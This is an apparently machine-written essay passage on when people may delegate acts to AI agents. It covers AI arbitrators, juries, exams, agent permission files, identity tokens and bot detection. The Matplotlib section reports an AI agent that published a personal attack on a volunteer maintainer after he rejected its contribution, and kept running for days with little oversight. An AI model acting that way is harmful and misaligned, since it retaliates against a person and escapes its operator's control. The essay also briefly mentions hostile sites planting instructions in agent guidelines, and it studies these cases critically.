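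The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises that its AI arbitrator cuts costs by 35–45% and delivers decisions 20–25% faster. At first, these figures were based on little practical experience. In October 2025, before the launch, the AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* already reported the same time saving from early testing. By March 2026, the system had still not issued an award, partly because both sides have to consent, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026).

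Removing the human would be legally risky. French law requires an arbitrator to be a natural person. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the law professor Amy Schmitz doubts that US courts would have to enforce an award that no human had approved.

California has gone further with a law, signed on 30 September 2026, that forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, according to GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). The law makes no exception for parties who agree. According to Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026), an earlier version would have kept the AAA's system out of California arbitrations. The final wording could have the same effect, since a draft that weighs the evidence and proposes a winner looks like part of the decision.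 An arbitrator might reply that it is only a draft until a human adopts it. Federal arbitration law could also override the state's rule if a court finds that the two conflict.

### Arbitrators accused of delegating in secret

In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a customer of the video game company Valve asked a federal court in California to cancel an arbitration award. The customer alleged that the arbitrator had relied on AI, and so had not given the parties the human decision they had agreed to. The petition cited statements that appeared nowhere in the evidence, such as a remark about horror elements in the children's game Roblox. A law clerk had also asked ChatGPT whether AI had written the Roblox paragraph, and it answered that AI probably had.

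That answer was poor evidence, because a chatbot cannot reliably recognise AI-written text. Valve replied that LaPaglia's own lawyer in the arbitration had recently been in trouble for citing cases that AI had invented, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025). The court dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, because the case raised no question of federal law and the sum in dispute was too small. It did not decide whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether that would have mattered.

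In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* after concluding that the arbitrator had improperly delegated the decision to AI. The arbitrator had dismissed a claim for 1,225,000 Canadian dollars because the claimants had missed a 90-day deadline. None of the legal sources cited in the award existed. The annulment was the first publicly reported case of its kind, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026).

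The arbitrator gave a different account to a trade publication. He said he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. If so, the tool supplied support for a decision he had already made, and "delegated" is a less accurate word for how he used it. But the parties still received an award whose only legal authorities were fictitious. The judge said that an award might survive if AI had played only a minor part, and compared acceptable AI use to help from a law clerk.

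Invented sources exposed this arbitrator's reliance on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone would detect excessive reliance without such an obvious error. A party could not hide marker phrases in its evidence to detect AI use, as ICML could in its papers, without tampering with the case. As AI tools make fewer mistakes, secret delegation will become harder to prove, and rules will depend more on arbitrators reporting their own use.

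Some judges already do this. LawNext's *Should Courts Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a 2025 appeal about a dog left in a hot car, in which Judge Joshua Deahl asked ChatGPT whether this would harm the dog and discussed the answer in his dissent. Readers can see what Deahl asked and judge the argument for themselves, though they may think asking ChatGPT was a poor way to establish common knowledge.

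### Jurors who consult a chatbot

Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a Georgia court stopped jury selection in a murder trial after a prospective juror allegedly looked into the case and told others waiting for questioning. The court found out before the trial started, so it had no verdict to reconsider.

The Ninth Circuit's *Conduct of the Jury*, a model instruction for judges, tells jurors not to search the internet or do any other research about the case. It explains that witnesses testify under oath and the trial tests what they say, whereas outside information may be wrong or misleading. The instruction clearly forbids asking ChatGPT about the defendant, though it does not mention AI.

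Suppose a juror instead types notes of the testimony into a chatbot and asks which witness is more believable. The juror has handed over the decision they are there to make, but they have not looked anything up, and the instruction against talking to "anyone" about the case arguably doesn't cover a chatbot. The U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Opening Instructions* cover this better: "You and only you will be the judges of the facts."

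National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026) recommends that lawyers ask for jury instructions that name generative AI. A juror who asks a chatbot what negligence means may get a confident definition from the wrong state's law. The article identified no reported civil verdict that a court had overturned because of a juror's AI use as of June 2026, but such use is hard to discover. A court that discovered it would still have to work out what the juror asked and whether the answer affected the verdict.

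A judge needs only one sentence to name AI explicitly. At the end of November 2026, a federal judge in Illinois did something similar for lawyers, after one had read a chatbot's answers during a hearing. According to *US judge bars use of AI in her courtroom* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026), she wrote in the order that the new rule reflects what the court "previously thought went without saying".

### Less bias and the other purposes of a jury

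Kennedy suggested that developers might be able to train models to be unbiased in a way that is impossible with people. An experiment in *Judge AI* (2025) gives this some support. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. They varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. The human judges showed the opposite pattern.

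The model was therefore better at ignoring a legally irrelevant fact. But the study used one older model and one appeal, and did not test for racial bias or for the ability to judge which witness to believe. Jon Guze, a legal fellow quoted by Cade, points to well-publicised cases of AI bias both against minorities and in their favour.

A jury is also meant to represent the community. US courts have to draw jurors from a fair cross-section of local people, so those who judge a teenager may include somebody who grew up nearby. Eisha Jain, a law professor on the UNC panel, said that real jurors talk about their own lives, including how they made decisions at 15. Twelve copies of one model would add no such experience and, like survey agents built on the same model, would probably share errors. Their bias would be easier to measure than a human jury's, because researchers could rerun a case a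 thousand times. Measuring it would help make verdicts fairer, but local people would still have no part in them.

Jurors are only partly accountable for their verdict. They do not have to give reasons, and a judge cannot punish them for an unpopular acquittal. But lawyers question them before the trial, and afterwards the judge can ask each of them in open court, in front of the defendant, whether they agree with the verdict. With AI jurors, no person would have to stand by the verdict. AI jurors could produce pages of reasons, which would make some biased reasoning easier to spot, but those reasons may not be what produced their answer.

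Secret deliberation lets jurors speak frankly and protects them from threats and revenge. It also hides prejudice, and US courts usually refuse to hear evidence of what jurors said to one another, with an exception for clear racial bias. AI jurors have no families to threaten, so a court could publish their whole discussion, as UNC did. The case for AI is fairly strong here, but whoever runs the system could influence thousands of results, as with AI delegates in elections.

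A jury can acquit a defendant even when the evidence proves guilt, and the prosecution generally cannot appeal. Lawyers call this jury nullification. Before the American Civil War, some northern juries refused to convict people who had helped others escape from slavery. In the twentieth century, all-white southern juries used the same power to acquit white men who had killed Black people. A model that applied the law regardless of sympathy might have prevented those acquittals, but it would also have convicted the people who helped others escape.

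Jain doubts that AI jurors would ever ask why a case was in a criminal court at all. A developer could tell them to consider it, but someone would then have to write down when the jurors may disregard the law. If the government wrote or approved that instruction, the jury would no longer be an independent check on the government.

Most of these objections do not refute Kennedy's argument from efficiency. Most American defendants never get a jury trial, because they plead guilty in return for a lighter sentence. For them, the alternative to an AI jury may be no trial. An AI jury might be an improvement if defendants could choose it freely and kept the right to a human one. But prosecutors already offer better terms to defendants who give up a trial, and they could do the same for those who give up human jurors.

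## When delegation should be allowed, disclosed or refused

When a customer has an agent buy batteries, the shop still gets paid, but when a student has an agent take a quiz, the school no longer learns anything about the student. A general rule on delegation has to account for that difference, even though both people were allowed to do the task themselves.

Grouping cases by the reason for keeping agents out puts some very different activities together. Exams, opinion polls, jury verdicts and marriage vows all depend on a particular person, so even excellent work by an agent can be useless to the people who asked for it. Elections also depend on particular people, but they limit everyone to an equal share as well, as a concert organiser may do with tickets. Airlines and shops mostly need payment and correct details, though their rules may protect other things too.

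### A general right to delegate

Pattison and colleagues argue that the law should presume that anyone entitled to use a service may use it through an agent they have authorised, because the agent only exercises a right its user already has. On this view, a website operator has no more reason to require customers to use the site themselves than to require a particular browser.

They mainly compare agents to medical surrogates, arguing that a hospital that ignored a daughter deciding for an unconscious patient would be overriding the patient. Account sharing is a more awkward comparison, because sites can stop subscribers from lending an account to a friend and could claim the same right over agents. They answer that the friend might otherwise have paid for a subscription, whereas the agent would not have.

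They pair this right with duties for websites and agents. Websites would disclose which agents they block and why, and agents would identify themselves and the people they act for. Where people may browse anonymously, an agent could show that somebody had authorised it without saying who. A site could restrict agents only in response to a concrete risk, supported by past incidents or safety tests. The restriction would have to reduce that risk and do more good than harm, and no milder measure could be sufficient. These conditions could allow limits that prevent fraud or protect other people's privacy, but not a ban that protects the site's own assistant from competition.

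The argument is convincing for entitlements, such as reading an article one has paid for or downloading one's own bank statement. It fails when an act has value only because a particular person does it. A student is entitled to sit an exam but has no right to a mark for somebody else's answers, and so cannot pass such a right on to an agent. The surrogate analogy has the same limit, since a daughter who may refuse surgery for her father still cannot cast his vote or take his driving test.

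Pattison and colleagues partly allow for this with their exception for human spaces. They also accept Wikipedia's decision to ban TomWikiAssist, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude that began editing and writing articles in March 2026. The agent admitted to being an AI and did little damage, but hundreds like it could overwhelm the volunteers who check edits.

However, they treat human-only spaces as rare and expect whoever runs one to justify it with evidence of harm. That is the wrong burden of proof for exams, polls and juries, which normally require a human. A bereavement group with a good reason to keep agents out would also struggle to prove that one polite agent had harmed anybody.

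### The case for platform control

A platform's simplest argument is that it owns the servers. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court confirmed that companies generally have no duty to help their competitors. Pattison and colleagues reply that they are proposing new law, and that owners already have to put up with screen readers and ad blockers. A better argument for platform control is that the platform knows its own weak points and can react to an attack within minutes. It is also responsible to people other than the agent's user. If someone lets an agent into a messaging account, the agent can read messages from friends who never agreed to that.

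Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, compare three arrangements: the platform decides, the user decides, or agents that pass a safety check get protected access. They focus mainly on investment. A developer may spend months adapting an agent to one site, and a user may spend weeks setting it up. If the platform can then block the agent or demand a share of the proceeds, the developer and the user both have reason to invest less, which economists call the hold-up problem.

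In their model, the user, the agent's developer and the platform bargain over the value they create together. Each receives its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over every order in which the three could join. The developer's payoff is

(2V + UA + AP − 2UP) / 6

where V is the value all three create together, minus expected harm. UA is what the user and the agent could achieve without the platform's cooperation, AP what the agent and the platform could achieve without the user, and UP what the user and the platform could achieve without the agent.

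Suppose V is 12, UP is 6 and AP is 3. If the platform can block agents, UA is 0 and the developer gets 2.5, the user 4 and the platform 5.5. If users have a right to delegate and UA rises to 3, the developer gets 3, the user 4.5 and the platform 4.5. The right shifts one unit from the platform to the developer and the user, which gives them more reason to invest.

But the developer also bears only a third of any harm the agent causes, because harm reduces V and the developer gets a third of V, so it has too little reason to make the agent safe. Zhang and Xu conclude that neither side should have complete control, and that platform control works best where identity, privacy and risks to third parties matter most.

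In the main simulation, the loss compared with an ideal outcome was 19.5% when the platform decided, 17.5% when users decided and 9.5% with certification. The inputs were illustrative, not estimated from real platforms. The advantage of certification also depends heavily on the simplifying assumption that the same spending makes an agent both safer and more useful, so a safety standard automatically makes agents more useful. In the shopping example, the gain from more productive agents was about 75 times the gain from lower risk. A real developer might instead spend the money on audit logs that don't make the agent more useful to the shopper.

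The hold-up argument is sounder because it assumes only that a platform can change its policy after others have invested. It gives shops a good reason to publish stable conditions for agents, but it has little bearing on exams or juries, because the model assumes that the agent's work is worth having.

### Conditions between a person and an agent

Even when the other party has no objection, people can delegate badly. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, proposes five conditions for a legitimate delegation:

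- **Authorisation:** the user chose to delegate this activity and can withdraw the permission.
- **Bounded scope:** the agent has clear limits, such as a maximum price.
- **Intelligible oversight:** the user can find out what the agent did and why.
- **Contestability:** the user can interrupt, correct or reverse its actions.
- **Preserved capacities:** the user stays able to supervise and judge the work.

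Broad consent to a product's terms does not meet the authorisation condition. For example, a traveller who agreed to "AI features" when installing a browser has not asked the browser to buy flights.

The condition on preserved capacities is the most unusual, because it concerns what happens after months of successful delegation. Someone who no longer reads tenancy agreements may stop noticing when an agent misreads one. Mateescu cites a survey of 666 people in which frequent users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking, but acknowledges that it did not study agents. Such a survey also cannot show that the tools caused the difference.

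These conditions cover only the relationship between user and agent. A student who authorised an agent to do one quiz, read its log and corrected two answers would meet at least the first four conditions while still deceiving the teacher. Responsible delegation requires meeting these conditions and also considering what the other people involved are owed.

### Four questions in order

The arguments above combine into a test for anyone writing a rule about agents or deciding what to do when no rule exists.

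1. **Is the person's own performance the point?** If so, refuse to let an agent do that part. It may still help with the rest.
2. **Is there one share per person?** If so, an agent may use its principal's share and no more, and the organiser may ask for proof that the principal is a distinct person.
3. **Would the other party decide differently if it knew?** If so, the agent or its principal has to disclose that an agent is acting.
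4. **Does the restriction protect a real interest?** If so, the restriction should stand, provided that no milder measure would do. If not, allow the agent.

The order matters because disclosure does not solve every problem. A juror who admits that a chatbot chose the verdict has still not decided the case, and a broker who labels all 1,000 agents buying tickets has still taken too many seats. Disclosure comes before the question about restrictions because a shop cannot apply even a fair speed limit to agents it cannot recognise.

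Organisers could abuse the first question by claiming that personal participation is the point of every activity. One check is to ask what would become worthless if an agent did the act perfectly. A shop selling batteries, for instance, still makes the sale if an agent places the order.

The question about disclosure applies only to decisions the other party is entitled to make. Even if a landlord would reject a repair request because the tenant used an agent to type it, the landlord has no right to do so, and the tenant doesn't have to disclose the agent.

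### Matplotlib and the rejected contribution

Open-source software projects are useful for trying out the test because volunteers run many of them and write their own rules. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun asked to add a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) reports that the agent was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. The agent then published a blog post attacking him personally. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the agent's complaint that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren’t welcome contributors".

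The agent's argument was that good code deserved to go in. But Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, explains that writing up the task had taken longer than making the change would have. The maintainers set such tasks aside so that new programmers can learn how to contribute, with experienced people helping them. The newcomer's own work was the point, so the right answer was refusal, however good the code. (The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having anyway.)

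For ordinary repairs, the maintainers mostly want working code, so the case for refusing agents has to rest on protecting the maintainers' time. An agent can produce requests much faster than volunteers can read them. Matplotlib's current *Contributing guide* bans agents from opening requests or commenting, and the project closes AI-generated answers to beginners' tasks. It allows contributors to use AI to understand existing code, get ideas or proofread, and its form asks them to disclose AI use. The Carpentries' *Generative AI Contributions Policy* has similar rules.

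The ban is reasonable, at least until projects have an easy way to link agents to people. A limit on requests per person would be milder and might let a carefully supervised agent do useful work, but one person can open many accounts, and checking them would take up the time the volunteers are trying to save. A contributor is also in a weaker position than a paying customer because, as jmason.ie (2026) points out in a comment on the dispute, nobody promised that a project would accept every contribution.

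The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh, the operator had supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Nobody can check this account. The agent kept running for six days after publication. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was only pretending to be an agent.

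In any of these cases, Shambaugh had nobody to ask to take the post down. Mateescu's conditions are meant to protect the user, but here the lack of limits and oversight harmed a stranger. MJ Rathbun was fairly obviously an agent, so an "AI" label would have added little. Disclosure also has to give the other party a way to reach somebody responsible, even if that person's name stays private.

### The cases compared

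In this table, a dash means that an earlier answer has settled the matter.

| Act | Own performance the point? | One share per person? | Would knowing matter? | Real interest behind a limit? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam or graded coursework | Yes | – | – | – | Refuse; a tool may write down the student's answers |
| Opinion survey | Yes | – | – | – | Refuse; allow typing and translation |
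| Everyday online purchase | No | No | Yes, to the shop | Partly: security and traffic | Disclose, then allow under security conditions |
| Tickets with a limit per buyer | No | Yes | Not if the limit holds | Yes, fair distribution | Allow within the limit |
| Flight booking or similar contract | No | No | Seldom | Seldom | Allow; the traveller is normally bound |
| Marriage vow, oath or testimony | Yes | – | – | – | Refuse; allow help with the paperwork |
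| Public election | Yes | – | – | – | Refuse to let an agent choose or cast the vote; allow advice |
| Asset manager's shareholder votes | No | No, one vote per share | Yes, to clients | Yes, the duty to clients | Disclose; the manager stays responsible |
| DAO vote | Usually not | Usually not, votes follow tokens | Yes, to other members | Yes, for quorums and large payments | Disclose; members confirm major votes |
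| Comment to a regulator | No | No | Yes | Yes, an accurate picture of opinion | Disclose who chose the arguments |
| Peer review | Yes | – | – | – | Refuse the judging; allow agreed help |
| Jury verdict | Yes | – | – | – | Refuse |
| Arbitration award | Yes, unless the parties agree otherwise | No | Yes | Yes, a decision the parties can trust | Refuse in secret; allow by consent where the law permits |
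| Beginner's task at Matplotlib | Yes | – | – | – | Refuse |
| Ordinary repair at Matplotlib | No | No | Yes | Yes, volunteers' time | Disclose AI help; refuse unattended agents |

Some of these answers depend on what people think an activity is for. ICML and ICLR, for instance, differed on whether reviewers must judge papers personally. DAO members who believe voting should follow debate could likewise decide that each member must vote personally. The test cannot settle such disagreements, but to apply it, an organiser has to say what the activity is for before banning or admitting agents.

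### Disabled users

Suppose a blind customer cannot order groceries because the shop's checkout page is too badly built to work with a screen reader. An agent could read the page and press the right buttons. The shop may have good reason to limit automated traffic, but it could do that by capping how fast agents send requests, which would still let this customer order. A complete ban therefore fails the test.

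Disclosure needs more care, because labelling an agent could reveal that its user has a disability. The best protection is to give every agent the same label, without stating why the person uses one. If thousands of customers use agents to save time, people can infer almost nothing about any one of them from the label. An exam centre needs to know why a candidate wants a scribe, but it doesn't have to tell the person who marks the paper.

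The hardest cases are those where the disability affects what the organiser wants from the person. For example, a stroke patient who has trouble finding words may want to answer a survey about hospital care. An agent that expands "nurse, night, slow" into a paragraph may be inventing an opinion. It could instead offer several short interpretations and let the patient pick one or reject them all. If the patient cannot confirm any of them, a relative's answer, labelled as such, would be more honest than the agent's guess.

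### Unfair terms

If a gym lets people join with one click but makes them spend 20 minutes in a chat to leave, it should have to accept an agent that a member sends to cancel, even if its terms ban automated tools. The gym loses nothing it has a right to keep. The member doesn't owe it an explanation, because the gym has no decision to make about a valid cancellation.

If the ban is unfair, a member in the European Union may ignore it, because unfair terms in consumer contracts do not bind the consumer there. Elsewhere, a member who ignores the ban may risk a penalty. Pattison and colleagues suggest that the US Federal Trade Commission could treat some blocking of agents as unfair. It could also act against sites that promise full access while secretly blocking agents, since that may deceive customers. The commission would have trouble creating a general right of access, because courts have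 recently struck down several of its major rules.

A user's belief that a rule is unfair is a weak reason to disguise an agent, even though the disguise would often work, because people are poor judges of rules that get in their way. Many students, for example, think their exam rules are unfair. If a member complains openly, or cancels by letter and keeps a copy, somebody else can check whether the contract term is unfair. Disguise is easier to defend when the user has a clear legal right and no other practical way to exercise it.

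### Rules that do not mention agents

An earlier version of Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* asked for "authentic engagement" and told people who used AI to make sure they understood their changes and could explain them. It did not mention agents, but an agent whose operator never looks at the code plainly fails that standard.

When a rule doesn't say whether agents are allowed, the user can find a default from the first two questions. If the person's own performance is the point, or each person gets one share, the user should assume that an agent may not take over the act or claim an extra share. Otherwise the user can assume that an agent is allowed, and disclose its use where that matters. The cautious default is fair because asking an organiser usually takes one email, while a false exam result may mislead people for years. Organisers can refuse an agent's work even if the rule didn't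 mention agents, but they should hesitate to punish someone who read the rule differently and was open about using one.

### When everyone agrees

Two companies that want a quick answer can agree to let an AI system decide a dispute over a late delivery. Each gives up its right to a human decision, so the dispute no longer requires a person's judgement. Chess players do something similar when they agree that both may consult a computer.

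Consent justifies delegation only if the people who agree are the ones who would lose something. A teacher and a student at a nursing school might both agree to let an agent take the drug calculations test, but the patients who rely on the result had no say. A defendant and a prosecutor cannot speak for the public, which also has an interest in who decides guilt. California's new ban on delegating arbitration decisions to AI applies even when both sides consent, which looks excessive for two large companies with lawyers. The ban is easier to defend for a customer who accepted arbitration by opening an account and could refuse only by giving up the service.

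## How sites can state their rules and agents can identify themselves

A university can ban AI agents from its quizzes, but a student's browser agent has no standard place to look for that rule. The university also often cannot tell that an agent has opened the quiz. Solving both problems requires sites to publish their rules in a form that software can read, and agents to identify themselves in a way that sites can check.

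### Rules for crawlers and rules for agents

The oldest machine-readable format for site rules is robots.txt, which dates from 1994 and which Amazon used to tell AI companies' bots to keep out. It was designed for crawlers, programs that fetch page after page, for example to build a search index. The site's owner names a program and lists the parts of the site it may or may not fetch. That covers most of what a crawler does, but a browser agent also fills in forms, presses buttons and sends messages, and robots.txt has no rules for these actions. A university could use it to close the whole quiz section to agents, but an agent that obeyed couldn't then read the instructions aloud to a blind student.

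A 2026 Cloudflare scan that started from the 200,000 most visited domains found robots.txt on 78% of the sites, mostly written for search engines (Jesus and Morrison, *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*). Only 4% used the file to state what AI may do with their content. Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, and *terms.txt* (2026) points out that nothing enforces newer files in the same style, such as ai.txt, either.

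Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a file that covers actions as well as pages. Each rule combines a verb, a selector that picks out part of a page, and a yes or no. A course site that welcomes browsing but forbids quiz submissions might include these rules:

```json
"resource_rules": [
  {"verb": "read_content", "selector": "*", "allowed": true},
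  {"verb": "follow_link", "selector": "*", "allowed": true},
  {"verb": "submit_form", "selector": "#quiz", "allowed": false}
]
```

The asterisk stands for everything on the page, and "#quiz" stands for the form the site's designers labelled "quiz". The site would probably also need a rule against clicking the quiz's "Submit" button, because the format treats clicking and submitting as different actions.

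Site owners can attach conditions, such as a limit of ten posts an hour or a human's confirmation before each click. They can also write guidelines in ordinary English, such as a ban on sending other users direct messages, for behaviour that no single button controls.

The program that operates the agent's browser can check the button and form rules before every action and block a forbidden one, even if the language model has chosen it. The English guidelines are less dependable because the model has to interpret them. A hostile site could also use them to plant instructions, so Marro and colleagues recommend treating them as untrusted text.

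An agent can obey the quiz rule but still read the questions and give the student answers to type in. The university could also forbid agents to read the questions, but that would again shut out the blind student.

Nothing forces an agent to obey the file. Marro and colleagues expect the makers of popular agents to comply because sites would then have less reason to block them. This is plausible for shops and booking sites, which often want the business, but less so for quizzes, because a student who wants to cheat can pick an agent that ignores the file. Still, a mainstream browser that obeyed the file by default would stop some students from handing over a quiz on impulse.

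A competing proposal, *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), would give personal agents, subscribers' agents and training crawlers separate terms in a file called agents.txt. The server would apply the terms that match the purpose each visitor declares. A crawler could declare itself a personal agent unless the site had some way to check, though the paper argues that the scheme is no longer an honour system.

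### Authenticated delegation

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, describe how a site could check whom an agent acts for and what it may do. They extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing protocols that let people log in to one service through another or give an app access to their calendar. For the traveller who wants one refundable ticket to Denver for less than $400, the process could work like this:

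1. **The user's identity.** The traveller logs in to an identity provider, which issues a signed token with information about the traveller.
2. **The agent's identity.** The traveller registers the agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, which can include a unique identifier and a description of its abilities and limitations.
3. **The limits.** The traveller signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and sets the terms: one ticket, refundable, under $400, valid until Friday.
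4. **The site's check.** The agent presents the tokens to the airline, which verifies them and compares the order with the limits. An order for two non-refundable tickets would fail.
5. **Revocation.** The delegation token expires on Friday. If the traveller cancels it earlier, the airline can find out by checking an address listed in the token.

This would also help with the traveller's legal problem, because an airline that had accepted the token could hardly deny knowing the limits. But revoking the token would not undo a purchase the agent had already made.

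The limits are the hardest part to get right. "Refundable" could mean cash back or a voucher, and South and colleagues consider ordinary language too ambiguous to rely on for security. They suggest having an AI system turn the request into precise rules for the user to approve. But people who have to approve too many requests start to approve them without reading them.

Another difficulty arises when the traveller's agent delegates fare comparison to a second agent. Each handover should narrow the permissions, so that an agent meant only to look up prices cannot spend money. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, conclude that OAuth 2.0 handles a single handover well but not a chain of them. They found no standard that covers an agent's identity from creation to retirement. Many organisations haven't taken even the first step of giving agents their own identities. In a survey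 the paper cites, only 21.9% had done so, while 45.6% ran agents on shared keys.

### Signed web requests

A simpler scheme, Web Bot Auth, identifies the software without identifying its user. The agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, publishes one at a web address and keeps the other secret. The agent signs its requests with the secret key, and the site uses the published key to check the signature. An impostor can copy the name an agent gives in its user-agent string but cannot produce the signature without the secret key.

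*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the details. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. The 1 September 2026 version is a working draft, not yet a standard, at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet.

A valid signature proves only that someone with the secret key signed the request. It does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anybody authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can also start again at a new web address. The scheme is meant for honest operators who want sites to recognise their agents.

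Signing is optional, and not all agents do it. Some bot-detection companies have begun to support signatures, but Wang and colleagues report that four of their seven browser agents (Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern) do not take part. Agents that do sign can choose which requests to sign.

### Proof of a person

Ticket sellers and people running consultations may care more about whether each visitor is a different person than about which software the visitor uses. A personhood credential would let visitors prove this without revealing their names. A trusted issuer, perhaps a government, would give each eligible person at most one.

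*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes a version based on the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer by December 2026. The wallet shows the person's official identity record to an issuer, which signs a limited number of tokens without seeing them. This is like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto a document the signer never reads. The person's browser later uses one token to open a session on a participating site. The site can confirm that a trusted issuer signed the token but gets no information about the person from it. If the site shows the token to the issuer, the issuer cannot recognise it.

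The token proves that a person vouches for the browser or program making the request, but not, in Porcelli's words, "that they are the one reading". By design, the proposal lets people give tokens to their own programs, and the site cannot detect whether a person or a program is using one. A student could therefore use a genuine token to open a quiz and let an agent answer every question.

A stricter credential would not close this gap. Even if the student had to scan a fingerprint at login, the agent could take over a second later. Identity checks on survey platforms have the same weakness. Personhood credentials can help a concert organiser limit each fan to four tickets, because the organiser only has to count people, but they cannot show an examiner who worked out the answer.

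### Rented tokens, privacy and exclusion

People can also sell or lend their tokens. Porcelli calculates the most visitors one person can appear to be on a site before the tokens expire:

N ≤ k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ

Each k is the number of tokens that one of the site's accepted issuers gives a person. If a site accepts one issuer, which gives each person 30 tokens, then 200 people who sell all their tokens could supply 6,000 fake visitors. With one token each, they could supply only 200, and none of them could visit the site themselves in that period.

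The formula assumes that issuers are honest and that nobody can enrol twice under different pseudonyms. Today's wallets don't prevent repeat enrolment, because a user can delete one pseudonym and get another. In Idena, an earlier project that verified people by having them take tests at the same time, some participants rented out their keys.

The privacy protection is good but incomplete, because a site can still link visits through the visitor's network address. If the site and the issuer compare records, they can more easily pick out someone who collected tokens just before a visit. A government that ran the issuer would know who had collected tokens, though not what they read. It could also revoke a person's identity record to stop them from getting more tokens.

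Authenticated delegation usually reveals more, because its purpose is to connect an agent to a particular user. South and colleagues suggest credentials that disclose only the facts a site needs. For example, a wine shop might learn that the customer is an adult without seeing a date of birth.

A site that accepted only Porcelli's tokens would shut out most people outside the EU, as well as residents who have no identity documents or cannot use a wallet. It could accept tokens from other issuers, but anyone who qualified with several of them would get more tokens, which would raise the limit on fake visitors. The puzzles many sites now use also exclude people. Porcelli notes that they have become harder for humans while software has become able to solve them.

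### What detection achieves

Sites can also try to recognise agents that don't identify themselves. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) tried six agents on test sites with common defences. Some agents got past every defence, but the researchers could still tell all six from humans and from one another. Features meant to hide the agents often made them easier to detect. Many sites could therefore detect more agents than they do now.

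Laboratory results probably overstate how well classifiers would identify agents elsewhere. The classifier built by Wang and colleagues was almost perfect on the kinds of task it had trained on. When they tested it on a new kind of task using behaviour alone, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.999 to as low as 0.63. Some of the new errors may have come from confusing one agent with another, rather than an agent with a human.

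Adding technical details about the browser kept the score above 0.93. But those details partly reflected the few machines the researchers ran the agents on, so they might help less when agents run on thousands of customers' computers. The classifier also cannot identify an agent that was not in its training data.

### Why honest agents get blocked

Cloudflare caught only one agent, Manus, in the test by Wang and colleagues. Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, and the researchers suspect that Cloudflare recognised it because it identified itself.

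de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, found a similar pattern among merchants. They visited four large ones with two programs that openly declared themselves to be automated. Three merchants refused both programs at the pages with their offers. The researchers then visited those three with an ordinary browser that an AI assistant operated while a person approved each step. It sent no label announcing an agent, and it could read all three sites.

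In a larger check of 555 merchants' sites, neither declared program could read the home page on 105 of them (18.9%). The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retail sites and 43% for the 35 travel sites.

The comparison with an ordinary browser covers only three merchants, each observed on one day from Ontario. The programs also used an unfamiliar name, so a merchant that refused them might admit a well-known company's agent. The merchants had some reason for caution, since a program can use any name. A signature would at least let them recognise a program that had behaved well before.

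Even so, the results suggest that Perplexity's reason for not labelling its agent on Amazon applies at other shops too. Blocking a labelled agent is right for a quiz, but if few agents identify themselves, a university shouldn't conclude that few are taking its quizzes.

### What the law requires agents to disclose

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An agent that chats with a hotel receptionist is fairly clearly covered. An agent that fills in the hotel's booking form deals only with software, so the article probably doesn't require it to identify itself to the website. An agent's post in a class discussion is harder to classify, because classmates read it and may reply. The duty falls on the company that provides the agent,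 not on the student who uses it.

The United States has no federal law on AI identity, according to Otsuka and colleagues, but some states have narrower rules. Since July 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability. The law defines a bot as an online account whose actions are all or almost all automated, so it seldom covers a customer's own account that an agent uses occasionally. Since September 2025, Maine has required businesses to tell consumers about a chatbot that could pass for a human, but its law does not require a customer's agent to identify itself to a business.

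None of these rules clearly requires a student's agent to identify itself to a course platform, or a respondent's agent to identify itself to a pollster. A university or polling company that wants disclosure has to require it in its own terms.

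## How agents can be built to respect the limits

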